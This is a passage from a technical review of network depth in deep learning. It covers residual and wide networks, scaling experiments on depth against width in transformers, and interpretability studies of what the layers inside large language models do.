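The deeper network's higher training error is optimisation error. It is not estimation error, because a shortage of examples cannot explain why a network fits its own training examples badly. Nor is it approximation error, because the deeper network can compute everything the shallower one can. In He and colleagues' construction, the deeper network copies the shallower network's trained layers, and its added layers pass their input on unchanged. A ReLU layer can do this because the values it receives from another ReLU layer are never negative. Weights that match the shallower network's training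 error therefore exist, but training did not find them or any as good.

Vanishing gradients are an unlikely cause. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread, and their gradients did not shrink towards zero. Training three times as long did not remove the problem. Kaiming He and colleagues suspected that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, but did not establish the cause.

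Residual connections may reduce the difficulty of training deeper networks without eliminating it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compares simplified networks after a fixed number of passes through the data. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 in plain networks and by 1.5 in residual ones. The plain network with 44 layers also needed a learning rate one-tenth that of the others, which may account for part of its disadvantage.

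On CIFAR-10, residual networks kept improving up to depth 110 but not up to 1,202:

| Depth of residual network | Weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

(The figure for depth 110 is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%.) A plain network of depth 110 had an error above 60%. The residual network of depth 1,202, by contrast, had a training error below 0.1%, similar to that of the residual network of depth 110. Its higher test error therefore reflects a larger gap between training and test error, which He and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Randomly switching off residual layers during training reversed the order. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) lists test errors for this method of 5.23% at depth 110 and 4.91% at depth 1,202.

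The layers of deeper residual networks also made smaller corrections. Huang, Sun and Wu's generalisation bound for residual networks requires corrections that shrink in proportion to 1/L. These measurements show that the corrections shrink with depth, but they do not establish that rate.

### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

If a deep network has learned a function that no shallow network of similar size can represent, then a shallow network cannot learn to copy it. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, tested this by training shallow networks on the outputs of deep ones instead of on the original labels. As targets they used the scores that the deep network computes just before turning them into probabilities. On TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, the task is to recognise phonemes:

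| Network | Depth | Weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, trained on labels | 2 | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Fully connected, trained on labels | 4 | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Shallow, trained to imitate | 2 | 12 million | 21.6% |
| Larger shallow network, trained to imitate | 2 | 180 million | 20.0% |
| Convolutional, trained on labels | 5 | 13 million | 19.5% |

(The imitating networks had an extra layer without an activation function to speed up training. It can be merged into the next layer, so it does not add to the depth.)

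The third row shows that a network of depth 2 with 12 million weights can reach an error of 21.6%. Approximation error therefore cannot explain why the same kind of network had an error of 23.1% when trained on the labels, or why it did worse than the network of depth 4. The imitating networks saw the same 1.1 million training inputs as the others, with the labels removed. Ba and Caruana found that shallow networks trained on labels began to overfit before they had learned an accurate function. That suggests the cause is estimation error, with training a shallow network selecting a worse function from those that fit the labels. The imitated scores help because they show, for example, that one sound closely resembled another.

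This comparison somewhat favours the shallow network, because it was trained to imitate the average of nine convolutional networks, whereas the network of depth 4 was trained only on the labels. A deep network might also have improved with the better targets.

The results on CIFAR-10 were less convincing. The shallow network needed one convolutional layer and about 70 million weights, about 30 times as many as one of the four networks it imitated. Its error was 14.2% when it learned by imitation with a million additional unlabelled pictures, and 21.8% when it learned from labels alone. The four networks had an error of 11.0%.

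Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with much more accurate teachers and an automatic search for the best training settings and layer widths. The students imitated 16 deep networks whose averaged answers were 93.8% accurate. These are the accuracies for students with 10 million weights:

| Convolutional layers | Depth | Trained on labels | Trained to imitate |
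|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| 4 | 6 | 91.75% | 92.6% |

Imitation helped the shallowest student most, reducing the accuracy gap between one and four convolutional layers from about 7 points to about 5. Extra width did not close the remaining gap. A student with one convolutional layer and 31.6 million weights reached 87.7%, slightly less than one with two convolutional layers and 1 million weights. But the students did not need to be as deep as their teachers. The student of depth 6 had almost the same accuracy as the best single teacher, which had depth 11 and reached 92.8%.

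Depth helped much less without convolution. Fully connected students with 31.6 million weights reached 70.2% accuracy with one hidden layer, 74.3% with two and 71.5% with five. The benefit on these images therefore comes from stacking convolutional layers. This agrees with Poggio and colleagues' view that local connections supply part of a target's structure.

Urban and colleagues conclude that the networks need to be deep. This is good practical advice at these sizes, but their experiment does not prove that the shallow students have a large approximation error, because gradient descent may have failed to find good weights under every setting the search tried. Ba and Caruana's result is logically stronger, because a successful imitation proves that suitable weights exist.

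### Wide residual networks

Once residual connections had made extreme depth trainable, Zagoruyko and Komodakis asked whether it was a good use of weights. They made residual networks much wider and shallower, and compared them with a thin one of depth 1,001. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes:

| Depth | Width | Weights | Error, CIFAR-10 | Error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
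| 1,001 | thin | 10.2 million | 4.92% | 22.71% |
| 40 | 4 times the basic width | 8.9 million | 4.53% | 21.18% |
| 16 | 8 times | 11.0 million | 4.27% | 20.43% |
| 28 | 10 times | 36.5 million | 4.00% | 19.25% |

The network of depth 16 did better than the thin network of depth 1,001, which had about the same number of weights. With smaller training batches, the thin network reached 4.64% error on CIFAR-10, still the highest in the table. The network of depth 40 also trained eight times as fast as the thin one, because a graphics processor can compute the units of one layer in parallel but must compute the layers in sequence.

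Some depth was still useful. With the width fixed at 8 times the basic width, the error on CIFAR-10 was 4.81% at depth 16, 4.38% at depth 22 and 4.66% at depth 40. Going from depth 22 to depth 40 raised the error even though it doubled the number of weights.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis also compared networks with 40 layers and 2.2 million weights that differed only in how many layers each residual connection skips. The error was lowest, at 5.43%, when each connection skipped two layers. It rose to 5.65% for three layers and 5.93% for four, and they suspect this is because networks with fewer residual connections are harder to train. Skipping a single layer gave the highest error, 6.69%, so more connections are not always better.

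They conclude that the strength of residual networks lies in the residual blocks and that extreme depth is secondary. Their ImageNet results support a weaker version of this. They describe networks of similar size as about equally accurate whatever their depth, but the deeper one did better in each of the closest pairs, twice with fewer weights:

| Weights at depth 18 | Error at depth 18 | Weights at depth 34 | Error at depth 34 |
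|---|---|---|---|
| 25.9 million | 27.06% | 21.8 million | 26.77% |
| 45.6 million | 25.58% | 48.6 million | 24.50% |
| 101.8 million | 24.06% | 86.0 million | 23.39% |

At greater depths the difference nearly disappears. Among networks with 60 to 69 million weights, a wide network of depth 50 had an error of 21.9%, compared with 22.16% at depth 152 and 21.66% at depth 200. Thirty-four layers may therefore be too few for ImageNet, while 50 are about enough if they are wide.

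### Depth against width in language models

Experiments on language models usually compare loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Loss is measured in nats. Another common measure, perplexity, is e raised to the power of the loss, so an extra 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 10%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss depends strongly on the number of weights and only weakly on their arrangement. A transformer with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, both with well over a billion weights. A 3% difference matters because the loss falls slowly with size, roughly in proportion to (number of weights)^(−0.076). By that formula, a model with about a third fewer weights would have a 3% higher loss. Models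 with fewer than two layers, or with extreme ratios of depth to width, did clearly worse.

The best arrangement changes with size. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, trained transformers with 6 to 48 layers and up to about 600 million weights. At each size a network could be too shallow or too deep. From the sizes at which deeper networks began to win, they fitted this rule for the best number of layers L:

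ln(width) = 5.04 + 0.0555 L.

With the usual layer design, the best depth is then 12 layers for about 13 million weights, 24 for about 98 million and 48 for about 2.8 billion, though the last of these is already an extrapolation. For GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion weights and 96 layers, the rule gives 80 layers. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has a width of 7,168, it gives 69 layers, not far from the actual 61, although that model's layers differ considerably from those in the experiments.

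Levine and colleagues predicted a logarithmic rule from a theorem about simplified attention layers without ReLU. The theorem is about how strongly a network can make its output depend on combinations of inputs. This capacity grows doubly exponentially with depth up to log₃(width) layers, which is only about 6 layers for a width of 768. Beyond that threshold, depth and width contribute about equally. Under the theorem, raising the threshold by one layer requires tripling the width, but in the fitted rule it requires only 6% more width. The experiments therefore support the form of the prediction but not its rate. The theory also did not predict that deeper networks would do worse than shallow ones at small sizes.

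Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, kept the total number of weights fixed and paid for extra layers by narrowing the feed-forward steps:

| Weights | Best number of layers | Perplexity of one layer, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 5 | 1.59 times |
| 134 million | 12 | 1.86 times |
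| 374 million | 24 | 1.99 times |

Larger models could benefit from more layers, as in the experiments by Levine and colleagues. Most of the improvement came from the first few layers, and perplexity started to rise again once the feed-forward step became narrower than the model. Adding layers also increased the share of weights in attention, because every layer has a full attention step. Perplexity may have risen in the deepest models because of their narrow feed-forward steps rather than their number of layers.

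Petty and colleagues then tested whether depth helps models combine familiar parts in new ways, as the compositional explanation of depth suggests. They trained the models further on tasks such as translating sentences into logical formulas, and tested them on new combinations. Deeper models did better, but on three of the four tasks accuracy levelled off after 2 to 6 layers, at every model size. To check that the gain did not come only from better language modelling, they compared models at points in training where perplexity was equal. Deeper models still did better, up to about six layers.

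The models improved mostly at using a known word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as an object after seeing it only as a subject. They largely failed on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training, and extra layers did not change this. If layers matched the levels of a sentence, depth should help most with nested structures. The result is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the compositional explanation, although depth could still be useful for nesting, since training may not have found the right rule.

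### Are large language models too deep?

In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) argue that many large language models have far too many layers. They trained 30 transformers with up to 7 billion weights. In their main comparison, a model with 64 layers and 6.38 billion weights had a loss of 2.417, and one with 32 layers and 6.86 billion weights had a loss of 2.298. The deeper model's loss was 0.12 nats higher, which makes its perplexity about 13% higher.

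The difference in size explains little of this. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, having 7% fewer weights would raise the deeper model's loss by only about 0.013 nats. (Elsewhere the paper lists the sizes as 7.08 and 6.92 billion, with the deeper model larger, but the width in the training log matches 6.38 billion.) Both runs also seem to have been stable, at least at the end, when their logged gradient sizes were similar.

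A more serious concern is that every model used the same learning rate, although the best rate may depend on depth and width. The only reported test of learning rates was at 16 layers, where losses ranged from 3.05 to 3.15 across three rates. A badly matched learning rate could therefore account for much of a difference of 0.12. Each model was trained only once, with the same random seed, and the stated error margins describe fluctuations near the end of that run, not differences between runs. The listed batch size cannot be right for the largest models, because their logged number of steps would then cover about 18 billion tokens instead of the stated 140 billion.

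The results at 1 and 3 billion weights are more useful, because Fahim and Karim tried five depths at each size. The last column gives the best depth by the rule of Levine and colleagues:

| Weights | Loss at each number of layers | Levine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12: 2.847; 24: 2.821; 48: 2.839; 64: 2.897; 80: 2.978 | about 40 |
| 3 billion | 16: 2.553; 24: 2.534; 40: 2.519; 56: 2.585; 72: 2.681 | about 48 |
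| 7 billion | 32: 2.298; 64: 2.417 | about 54 |

Losses change little over a wide range of moderate depths and rise clearly at 64 layers and above. These results conflict less with Levine and colleagues than they seem to, because their rule also makes 64 layers too many for a model with 7 billion weights. Only two depths were tested at that size, so the best depth could be anywhere from well below 32 layers to somewhere between 32 and 64.

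These numbers contradict the paper's advice never to exceed about 2.5 × ln(width) layers. At 1 billion weights, only the 12-layer model is within this limit, and it did worse than those with 24 and 48 layers. At 3 billion, only the 16-layer model is within the limit, and it did worse than those with 24 and 40. The best model at 7 billion has 32 layers, although its limit is 21. The claim that well-known models are about four or five times too deep is extrapolated from this limit, so it has little support.

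The proposed cause is that gradients shrink exponentially on their way to the first layers. Fahim and Karim measured such a decline, but they measured it after 1,000 training steps, when the learning rate was still rising from zero. Their derivation cannot show that the gradient shrinks, because it starts from an upper bound on the gradient that grows with the number of layers. Small gradients also don't necessarily mean slow learning here, because the training method, AdamW, scales each weight's steps according to the recent size of its gradients.

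There is evidence that a transformer with a few billion weights gets somewhat worse beyond roughly 50 layers when the layers are standard and the training settings stay fixed.

### Very deep networks for control

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to control something, such as a simulated robot. These networks usually had two to five layers until 2025, when Kevin Wang and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,024 layers to reach assigned goals without demonstrations or rewards. Greater depth improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. Performance often jumped at particular depths, and deeper networks learned different behaviour, such as walking upright where shallow ones only fell towards the goal.

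For a simulated humanoid, doubling the network's depth from 4 to 8 at a width of 256 units per layer helped more than widening the depth-4 network to 2,048 units per layer, even though the wider network had many more weights.

The gains from depth also required residual connections, normalisation of each layer's values and a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. They depended on the learning method too. The method that benefited trains the network to recognise which situations lead to which goals, a task similar to classification, whereas methods that repeatedly update estimates of future reward gained little from depth. In one humanoid maze, performance was still improving at 1,024 layers, although only the part that judges actions was that deep. The part that chooses actions stayed at 512 layers because its training loss exploded at greater depth.

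### Stabilised and repeated layers

If training difficulties set the limit on useful depth, better training methods should raise it. Residual connections did this for images, and transformers have their own methods, such as DeepNet, which made it possible to train 1,000 layers. Fahim and Karim acknowledge that such methods might raise their critical depth, but did not test any. Even when 1,000 layers can be trained, they are not necessarily a good use of weights, as the thin residual network of depth 1,001 showed.

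A network can also apply the same layers repeatedly. Twelve layers applied four times perform 48 layers of computation in sequence with the weights of 12. This separates the effect of more computation steps from the effect of more weights, which ordinary experiments mix when they add layers. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) cites several experiments from 2025 in which extra layers or extra passes helped models solve Sudoku puzzles and mathematical problems. Petty and colleagues point out that repeated layers would avoid the narrow feed-forward steps in their deepest models, and that combining phrases into larger phrases may need the same operation at every level.

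Bordelon and colleagues analyse a repeated attention layer exactly on a simple task. The model receives P examples of an unknown linear rule with D coefficients and has to apply the rule to a new input. Each pass through the layer amounts to one step of gradient descent on those examples. Suppose that P = D, the examples contain no noise and the inputs have no special structure. If always answering 0 has a loss of 1, their general formula gives these values:

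| Passes through the layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

(Their separate formula for a single pass, 1/(1 + P/D)², gives 0.25, but their general formula leads to 1/(1 + P/D).) At larger numbers of passes, halving the loss takes about four times as many passes.

When examples far outnumber coefficients, the advantage of depth depends on how much the input statistics vary between tasks. If they are the same in every task, one pass is enough because training can store a correction for them in the weights. If they vary, no single stored correction fits every task, and extra passes keep reducing the loss however many examples the model receives.

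The stored correction can also make depth harmful. Suppose the variance of the inputs in some direction is r times what it was in training. After L passes, the loss from that direction is (1 − r)^(2L) times what it would be for always answering 0. After ten passes, this factor is about one millionth for r = 1.5 and about one million for r = 3. The error itself, not just a bound on it, grows exponentially with depth when r is greater than 2, so this happens only on inputs sufficiently unlike the training data.

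For language models, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) suggests that width limits how much a model can represent and depth limits how well it can transform what it represents. The solvable model similarly separates the two when tasks vary, with one loss term that falls with width N like N^(−a) and another that falls with the number of layers L like L^(−b). If computation grows like N²L, the best L for a given amount of computation is proportional to N^(a/b). Both exponents depend on the data, so even in this simple model no single ratio of depth to width is best for every task.

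## Measurements inside trained language models

Experiments that add layers can show whether depth lowers the loss, but not what the added layers do. When a model's weights are public, researchers can record the values it computes as it runs, or change those values and measure the effect. These measurements suggest that many layers in large language models do similar work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer builds something new from the output of the layers below it.

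### Four ways to examine a layer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, usually called the residual stream. Each layer adds a correction c to the list h that it receives and passes h + c to the next layer.

The simplest measurement compares c with h. The length of c divided by the length of h shows how much the layer changes the state. The cosine of the angle between them is negative if the layer removes part of what is already in the state, positive if it strengthens it, and near zero if it adds something in a new direction. The ratio of lengths tends to fall with depth even when every layer adds a correction of the same length. Suppose the state starts with length 1 and each layer adds a correction of length 1 in a random direction. The state entering the 64th layer has a length of about 8, so that layer's correction is only about an eighth as long as the state.

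Researchers can also skip a layer by passing h on unchanged, and measure how much the later layers' corrections and the final prediction change. They can skip it for only the first part of a text and measure the effect on later tokens, which shows whether those tokens use what the layer produced. A layer's output for one token can affect later tokens only through the layers above it, so late layers have few chances to affect them and the last layer has none.

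The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's output step to an intermediate state. It shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. An answer missing from this prediction may still be present in the intermediate state in a form that the output step cannot decode.

Researchers compare two models by fitting a linear map that predicts the state at one layer of the deeper model from the state at one layer of the shallower model. Repeating this for every pair of layers shows which layers correspond.

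### What the second half of the layers does

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) begin by showing that deeper models scored higher among 132 base models on a public leaderboard. Depth still predicted scores (p < 0.0001) in a regression that also included the width of the model and of its feed-forward steps. The regression left out the amount of training data, so it does not isolate the effect of depth.

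Their main measurements used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on only ten school mathematics problems. Around the middle of the network, the corrections suddenly became much smaller relative to the state and stayed small until the last few layers. Random corrections of equal length would have produced a gradual decline instead. At about the same point, the cosine turned from mostly negative to positive, and the logit lens's predictions began to approach the final prediction.

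Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the corrections of the layers after it, and almost none on later tokens. But it changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token and does not compute intermediate results for later use. These layers are still useful, because a model's training loss depends on those probabilities.

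For the linear maps they used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. The larger model seems to spread the same computation over more layers instead of adding new stages at the end. This result comes from a single pair of models, and part of the match is unavoidable, since both models begin with words and end with predictions.

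Llama models with 8 and 405 billion weights gave similar results, as did two smaller Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers seemed to work independently, and around layer 40 the model started to combine the information they had taken from earlier tokens.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned these observations into numbers. One of their measures places the effective depth where the average cosine turns from negative to positive. Another uses the logit lens and places it where the distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum. They compared Qwen 2.5 models with versions that had received further training on long written reasoning. These are the effective depths on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, as shares of all layers:

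| Weights | Layers | Cosine: original, reasoning | Logit lens: original, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 61%, 64% | 86%, 89% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 61%, 61% | 86%, 89% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 65%, 65% | 90%, 88% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73%, 73% | 94%, 91% |

Reasoning training hardly changed the effective depth, so reasoning models probably do better because they write more steps rather than because they compute more deeply for each token. Hu and colleagues describe the effective share of layers as stable across model sizes, although it rises somewhat on this test.

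The two measures give different counts of leftover layers. In the original 32-billion-parameter model, 17 of the 64 layers come after the turning point according to the cosine measure, but only 4 do according to the logit lens. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one model, the logit lens gave an effective depth of 7%, while the other two tests gave 75% and 89%.

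### Whether harder questions use more layers

If layers compose intermediate results, a model should use more layers on questions that need more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. They used 20 questions for each difficulty level of a mathematics test and 20 for each number of linked facts in another test. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of linked facts. Hu and colleagues likewise found that depth use changed little between choosing the ending of a sentence, school mathematics and contest mathematics.

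Both groups averaged over all the tokens in an answer, and many of those tokens may be easy even when the problem is hard. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) therefore used questions with single-token answers in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* Each question includes a story describing a chain of 2 to 10 family relations, and the model has to name the relation between two of the people. They used 100 stories for each chain length. Most of the smaller models showed no difference between short and long chains. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the correct answer became readable several layers earlier for easier stories.

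The pattern was clearer after Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on such stories, with answers to longer stories appearing at later layers. However, these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When only the attention steps were adjusted, and only to a limited extent, the models kept their language ability and handled longer stories, but their answers became readable at about the same layer for every length. Models can therefore use more layers for harder questions, but doing so did not come with better generalisation.

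### Three hypotheses about how layers lower the loss

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Yizhou Liu, Sara Kangaslahti and colleagues compare three explanations of how a network uses its layers. Under composition, each layer builds more abstract features from those below. Under smooth refinement, the layers take small steps along a smooth path, and adding layers makes the steps follow it more accurately. Under averaging, many layers make roughly the same correction with different errors, which partly cancel.

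Researchers measured the angle between each token's state before and after every layer. In Pythia-410m, an open model with 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the state by close to 90 degrees, and the middle layers each turned it by roughly 26 degrees. About 99.6% of tokens followed this pattern. The states of the rest stopped changing early, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers.

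Yizhou Liu and colleagues argue that, under composition, the representations of simple inputs should stop changing early, and deeper models should keep the same early layers and add new ones on top. The measurements go against that version of composition, but changes spread evenly across layers do not rule out composition in general. In the random hierarchy model, for instance, every input has the same number of levels, so a network that resolved one level per layer would not stop early on any of them.

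Successive corrections were also at large angles to each other, which is evidence against a smooth path. This is consistent with averaging only if the errors are large. If two corrections share a common part and have independent errors, an angle of 80 degrees between them implies that each error is about 2.2 times as long as the common part.

### Why averaging works without composition

Suppose the state needs a total correction t, and each of ℓ layers adds (t + e_i)/ℓ, where e_i is that layer's own error. The sum is t plus the average of the errors. If the errors are independent, average to zero over many inputs and have a typical size s, their average has a typical size of s/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the deviation, so the excess loss is proportional to

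s²/ℓ.

Going from 16 to 64 layers halves the deviation and divides the excess loss by four. No layer has to use another layer's result, so in this simple version one layer with ℓ times as many units could compute all the corrections in parallel.

Averaging reduces the errors only if they differ from layer to layer. In the worst case, every layer makes the same error, so the worst-case bound on the loss does not fall with depth. The rate 1/ℓ is typical when the errors are independent.

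### Fitting the loss of real models

To check whether real models follow this rate, Yizhou Liu and colleagues used reconstructed results from the Chinchilla experiments, a large set of training runs that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. They fitted the loss as a sum of four terms, for width m, number of layers ℓ and number of training tokens D:

loss = c_m/m^a + c_ℓ/ℓ^b + c_D/D^g + L₀.

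Excluding the 40 runs with the highest loss left 203. The fitted exponent for depth was b = 1.2 ± 0.3, where averaging would give 1. The exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. Replacing the depth ℓ with ℓ − 2, to leave out the first and last layers, gave b = 1.1 ± 0.2. The formula's average error was 0.4%, and it was about the same on runs held out from the fit.

The depth exponent is the least certain of the three, partly because the deeper Chinchilla models are usually also wider. A resampling test gave 1.01 ± 0.02, but its results should centre near the original estimate of 1.2, so the narrow margin is not very reliable. The fit also assumes that the effects of width, depth and data are additive.

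### Students that imitate a deep teacher

An exponent near 1 can come from averaging or from imperfectly trained smooth refinement. To tell the two apart, Yizhou Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks with 6 to 48 layers, the students, to reproduce the outputs of a 128-layer teacher. The students and teacher all had width 32, so a lack of width did not limit the students.

In one version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so its states followed a smooth path. Each layer of an ℓ-layer student takes a step of size 1/ℓ and makes an error of order 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, they add up to about √ℓ/ℓ² = ℓ^(−3/2), and squaring gives a loss of order 1/ℓ³. Doubling the depth should therefore divide the loss by eight. The measured exponent of 1/ℓ in the loss was near 1 early in training and approached 3 by the end.

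In the other version, every teacher layer had its own random weights, so its states moved more like a random walk. The students' exponent stayed near 1, and their layers made even, nearly perpendicular corrections, as in language models. A more accurate stepping scheme inside each student layer raised the exponent to about 4 for the smooth teacher, but left it near 1 for the teacher with random layers.

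These experiments support averaging rather than smooth refinement, with one reservation. When the smooth teacher's output probabilities were sharply peaked, training slowed so much that the exponent was still close to 1 when training ended. The same could happen in language models, because their predictions are often sharply peaked and their training usually stops while the loss is still falling. The experiments also do not test composition, because neither teacher had a hierarchy of simpler parts for a student to learn.

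### The best ratio of width to depth

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fix the exponents for width and depth at 1 and ask what shape a model should have. A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ weights. For a fixed N, the number of layers is ℓ = N/(12m²), so the part of the loss that depends on shape is

c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ = c_m/m + 12c_ℓm²/N.

At the minimum the derivative with respect to m is zero:

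−c_m/m² + 24c_ℓm/N = 0.

Putting N = 12m²ℓ back in and simplifying gives

m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ).

The 2 appears because 1% more width adds about 2% more weights, while 1% more layers adds only 1%. For the Chinchilla models, the fitted values are c_m = 381 and c_ℓ = 2.98, so the best width is about 64 times the number of layers. For the Pythia models, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 37.

With the Chinchilla values, a model with 1 billion weights should have about 27 layers and a width of about 1,750. With eight times as many weights, the number of layers and the width both double, and both terms halve. At a fixed width, going from 24 to 48 layers lowers the loss by 0.062 nats, and going from 48 to 96 lowers it by half as much.

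The exact ratio of width to depth matters little near the optimum. Liu and Gore state that ratios from about 20 to 180 raise the reducible loss (the part above L₀) by less than 5%, though their formula gives closer to 7% at both ends. Because the loss changes so little, it is hard to test the proportional rule against the logarithmic rule of Levine and colleagues, even though the two diverge for large models. At 175 billion weights, the proportional rule gives about 153 layers and the logarithmic rule gives 80.

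The formula also separates two reasons why too many layers can hurt. At 1 billion weights, it predicts a loss 0.08 nats higher with 80 layers than with 24, purely because the deeper model must be narrower. Fahim and Karim measured a difference of 0.16 nats. The remaining 0.08 nats could be optimisation error, which the formula leaves out.

### Normalisation and weak late layers

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute the weakness of late layers to where transformers normalise. Most current language models rescale the state to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward step, and then add the step's output to the state without rescaling. Leaving out details, a step computes

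h + f(h/σ),

where σ is the size of the state's entries. A small change in h changes the input of f by only 1/σ as much. Suppose f has slope 0.5. The step multiplies a small change by 1.5 if σ = 1, but by only 1.025 if σ = 20. Since σ grows as layers add their corrections, late layers come close to passing their input through unchanged. They could make up for this with larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages that.

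Sun and colleagues say in their summary that the variance σ² grows exponentially with depth, but they prove only that it grows at least linearly and at most exponentially. Leaving out constants, their formula adds σ to σ² at each layer, so σ rises by about 1/2 per layer and the variance grows like ℓ²/4, where ℓ is the layer number. Starting from 1, the variance would reach about 250 at the 32nd layer. Late layers would then weaken in proportion to 1/ℓ, but they would not become negligible.

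The experiments are more convincing than this theory. Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, without further training, and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Removing a late layer usually made little difference. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalises after each addition, late layers mattered most. Sun and colleagues then trained two models, each with 130 million weights, that differed only in where they normalised, and found the same contrast between them.

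One remedy for weak late layers multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, which slows the growth of the state. It lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in a model with 1 billion weights, and final loss from 2.69 to 2.50 in a model with 7 billion. In a model with 130 million weights, removing late layers did more damage with the remedy than without it. Some of the weakness of late layers therefore comes from the design of the network rather than the structure of language.

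In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with this scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary models with normalisation before each step improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. A design that widens the running state improved almost steadily up to 512 layers, although the result at 512 comes from a single run. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports another remedy, tested at a fixed 1.2 billion weights. A score for how useful the layers are fell from 0.75 to 0.53 when the number of layers rose from 16 to 32. Sharing some weights within attention and using only part of the feed-forward weights for each token restored the score to 0.75 and raised average accuracy by more than four points over the 16-layer model.

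### Circuits that span several layers

Some computations inside language models need more than one layer. The best-known example is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. One attention step records, for each token, which token came before it. A later attention step uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If "Mr Dursley" has already appeared in the text, this helps the model predict "Dursley" the next time it reads "Mr". Csordás and colleagues found pairs of layers in Llama that interact in this way, some of them far apart.

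Questions that link two facts provide further evidence. To identify "the capital of the country where the Louvre is", a model could first find France and then Paris. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) decoded the final answer from the last token's state in 71% to 86% of the questions that models answered correctly, typically by the middle or upper layers. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a trained model moved from the first fact to the second at layer 5.

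Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, decoded intermediate results from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. On questions that chain two facts, these results became readable in earlier layers than the final answer, as expected, but with three or four facts they often did not. On the 275 four-fact questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate result at layer 5.6. The researchers suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. However, being able to decode an answer at a layer does not show that the model uses it there.

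Language models can also have difficulty learning to reason in two steps without writing the steps out. In a November 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, most models stayed near random guessing on a very simple two-step task about birth years. Only the largest runs, with 8 billion weights and a trillion training tokens, began to show the ability, and it mostly vanished when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. Larger models with more training may do better.

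### How much of the compositional explanation survives

A model could have a few stages that build on each other, each spread over a group of similar layers. Yizhou Liu and colleagues tested this by disturbing the words "The Space Needle" in a sentence about its location, then restoring the correct state at one layer and one token at a time. In Pythia-12B, restoring the state in either of two groups of layers could bring back the answer "Seattle". This worked at the landmark's name in the earlier group and at the word "downtown" in the later one. Earlier experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues on three other models found similar groups, which covered roughly the same share of the layers in each model. Deeper models would then have larger groups, not more stages. This allows groups to build on each other while the layers within each group average. However, the smaller Pythia models rarely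 predicted "Seattle" even without the disturbance, so the evidence from the new test comes from only one model and one sentence.

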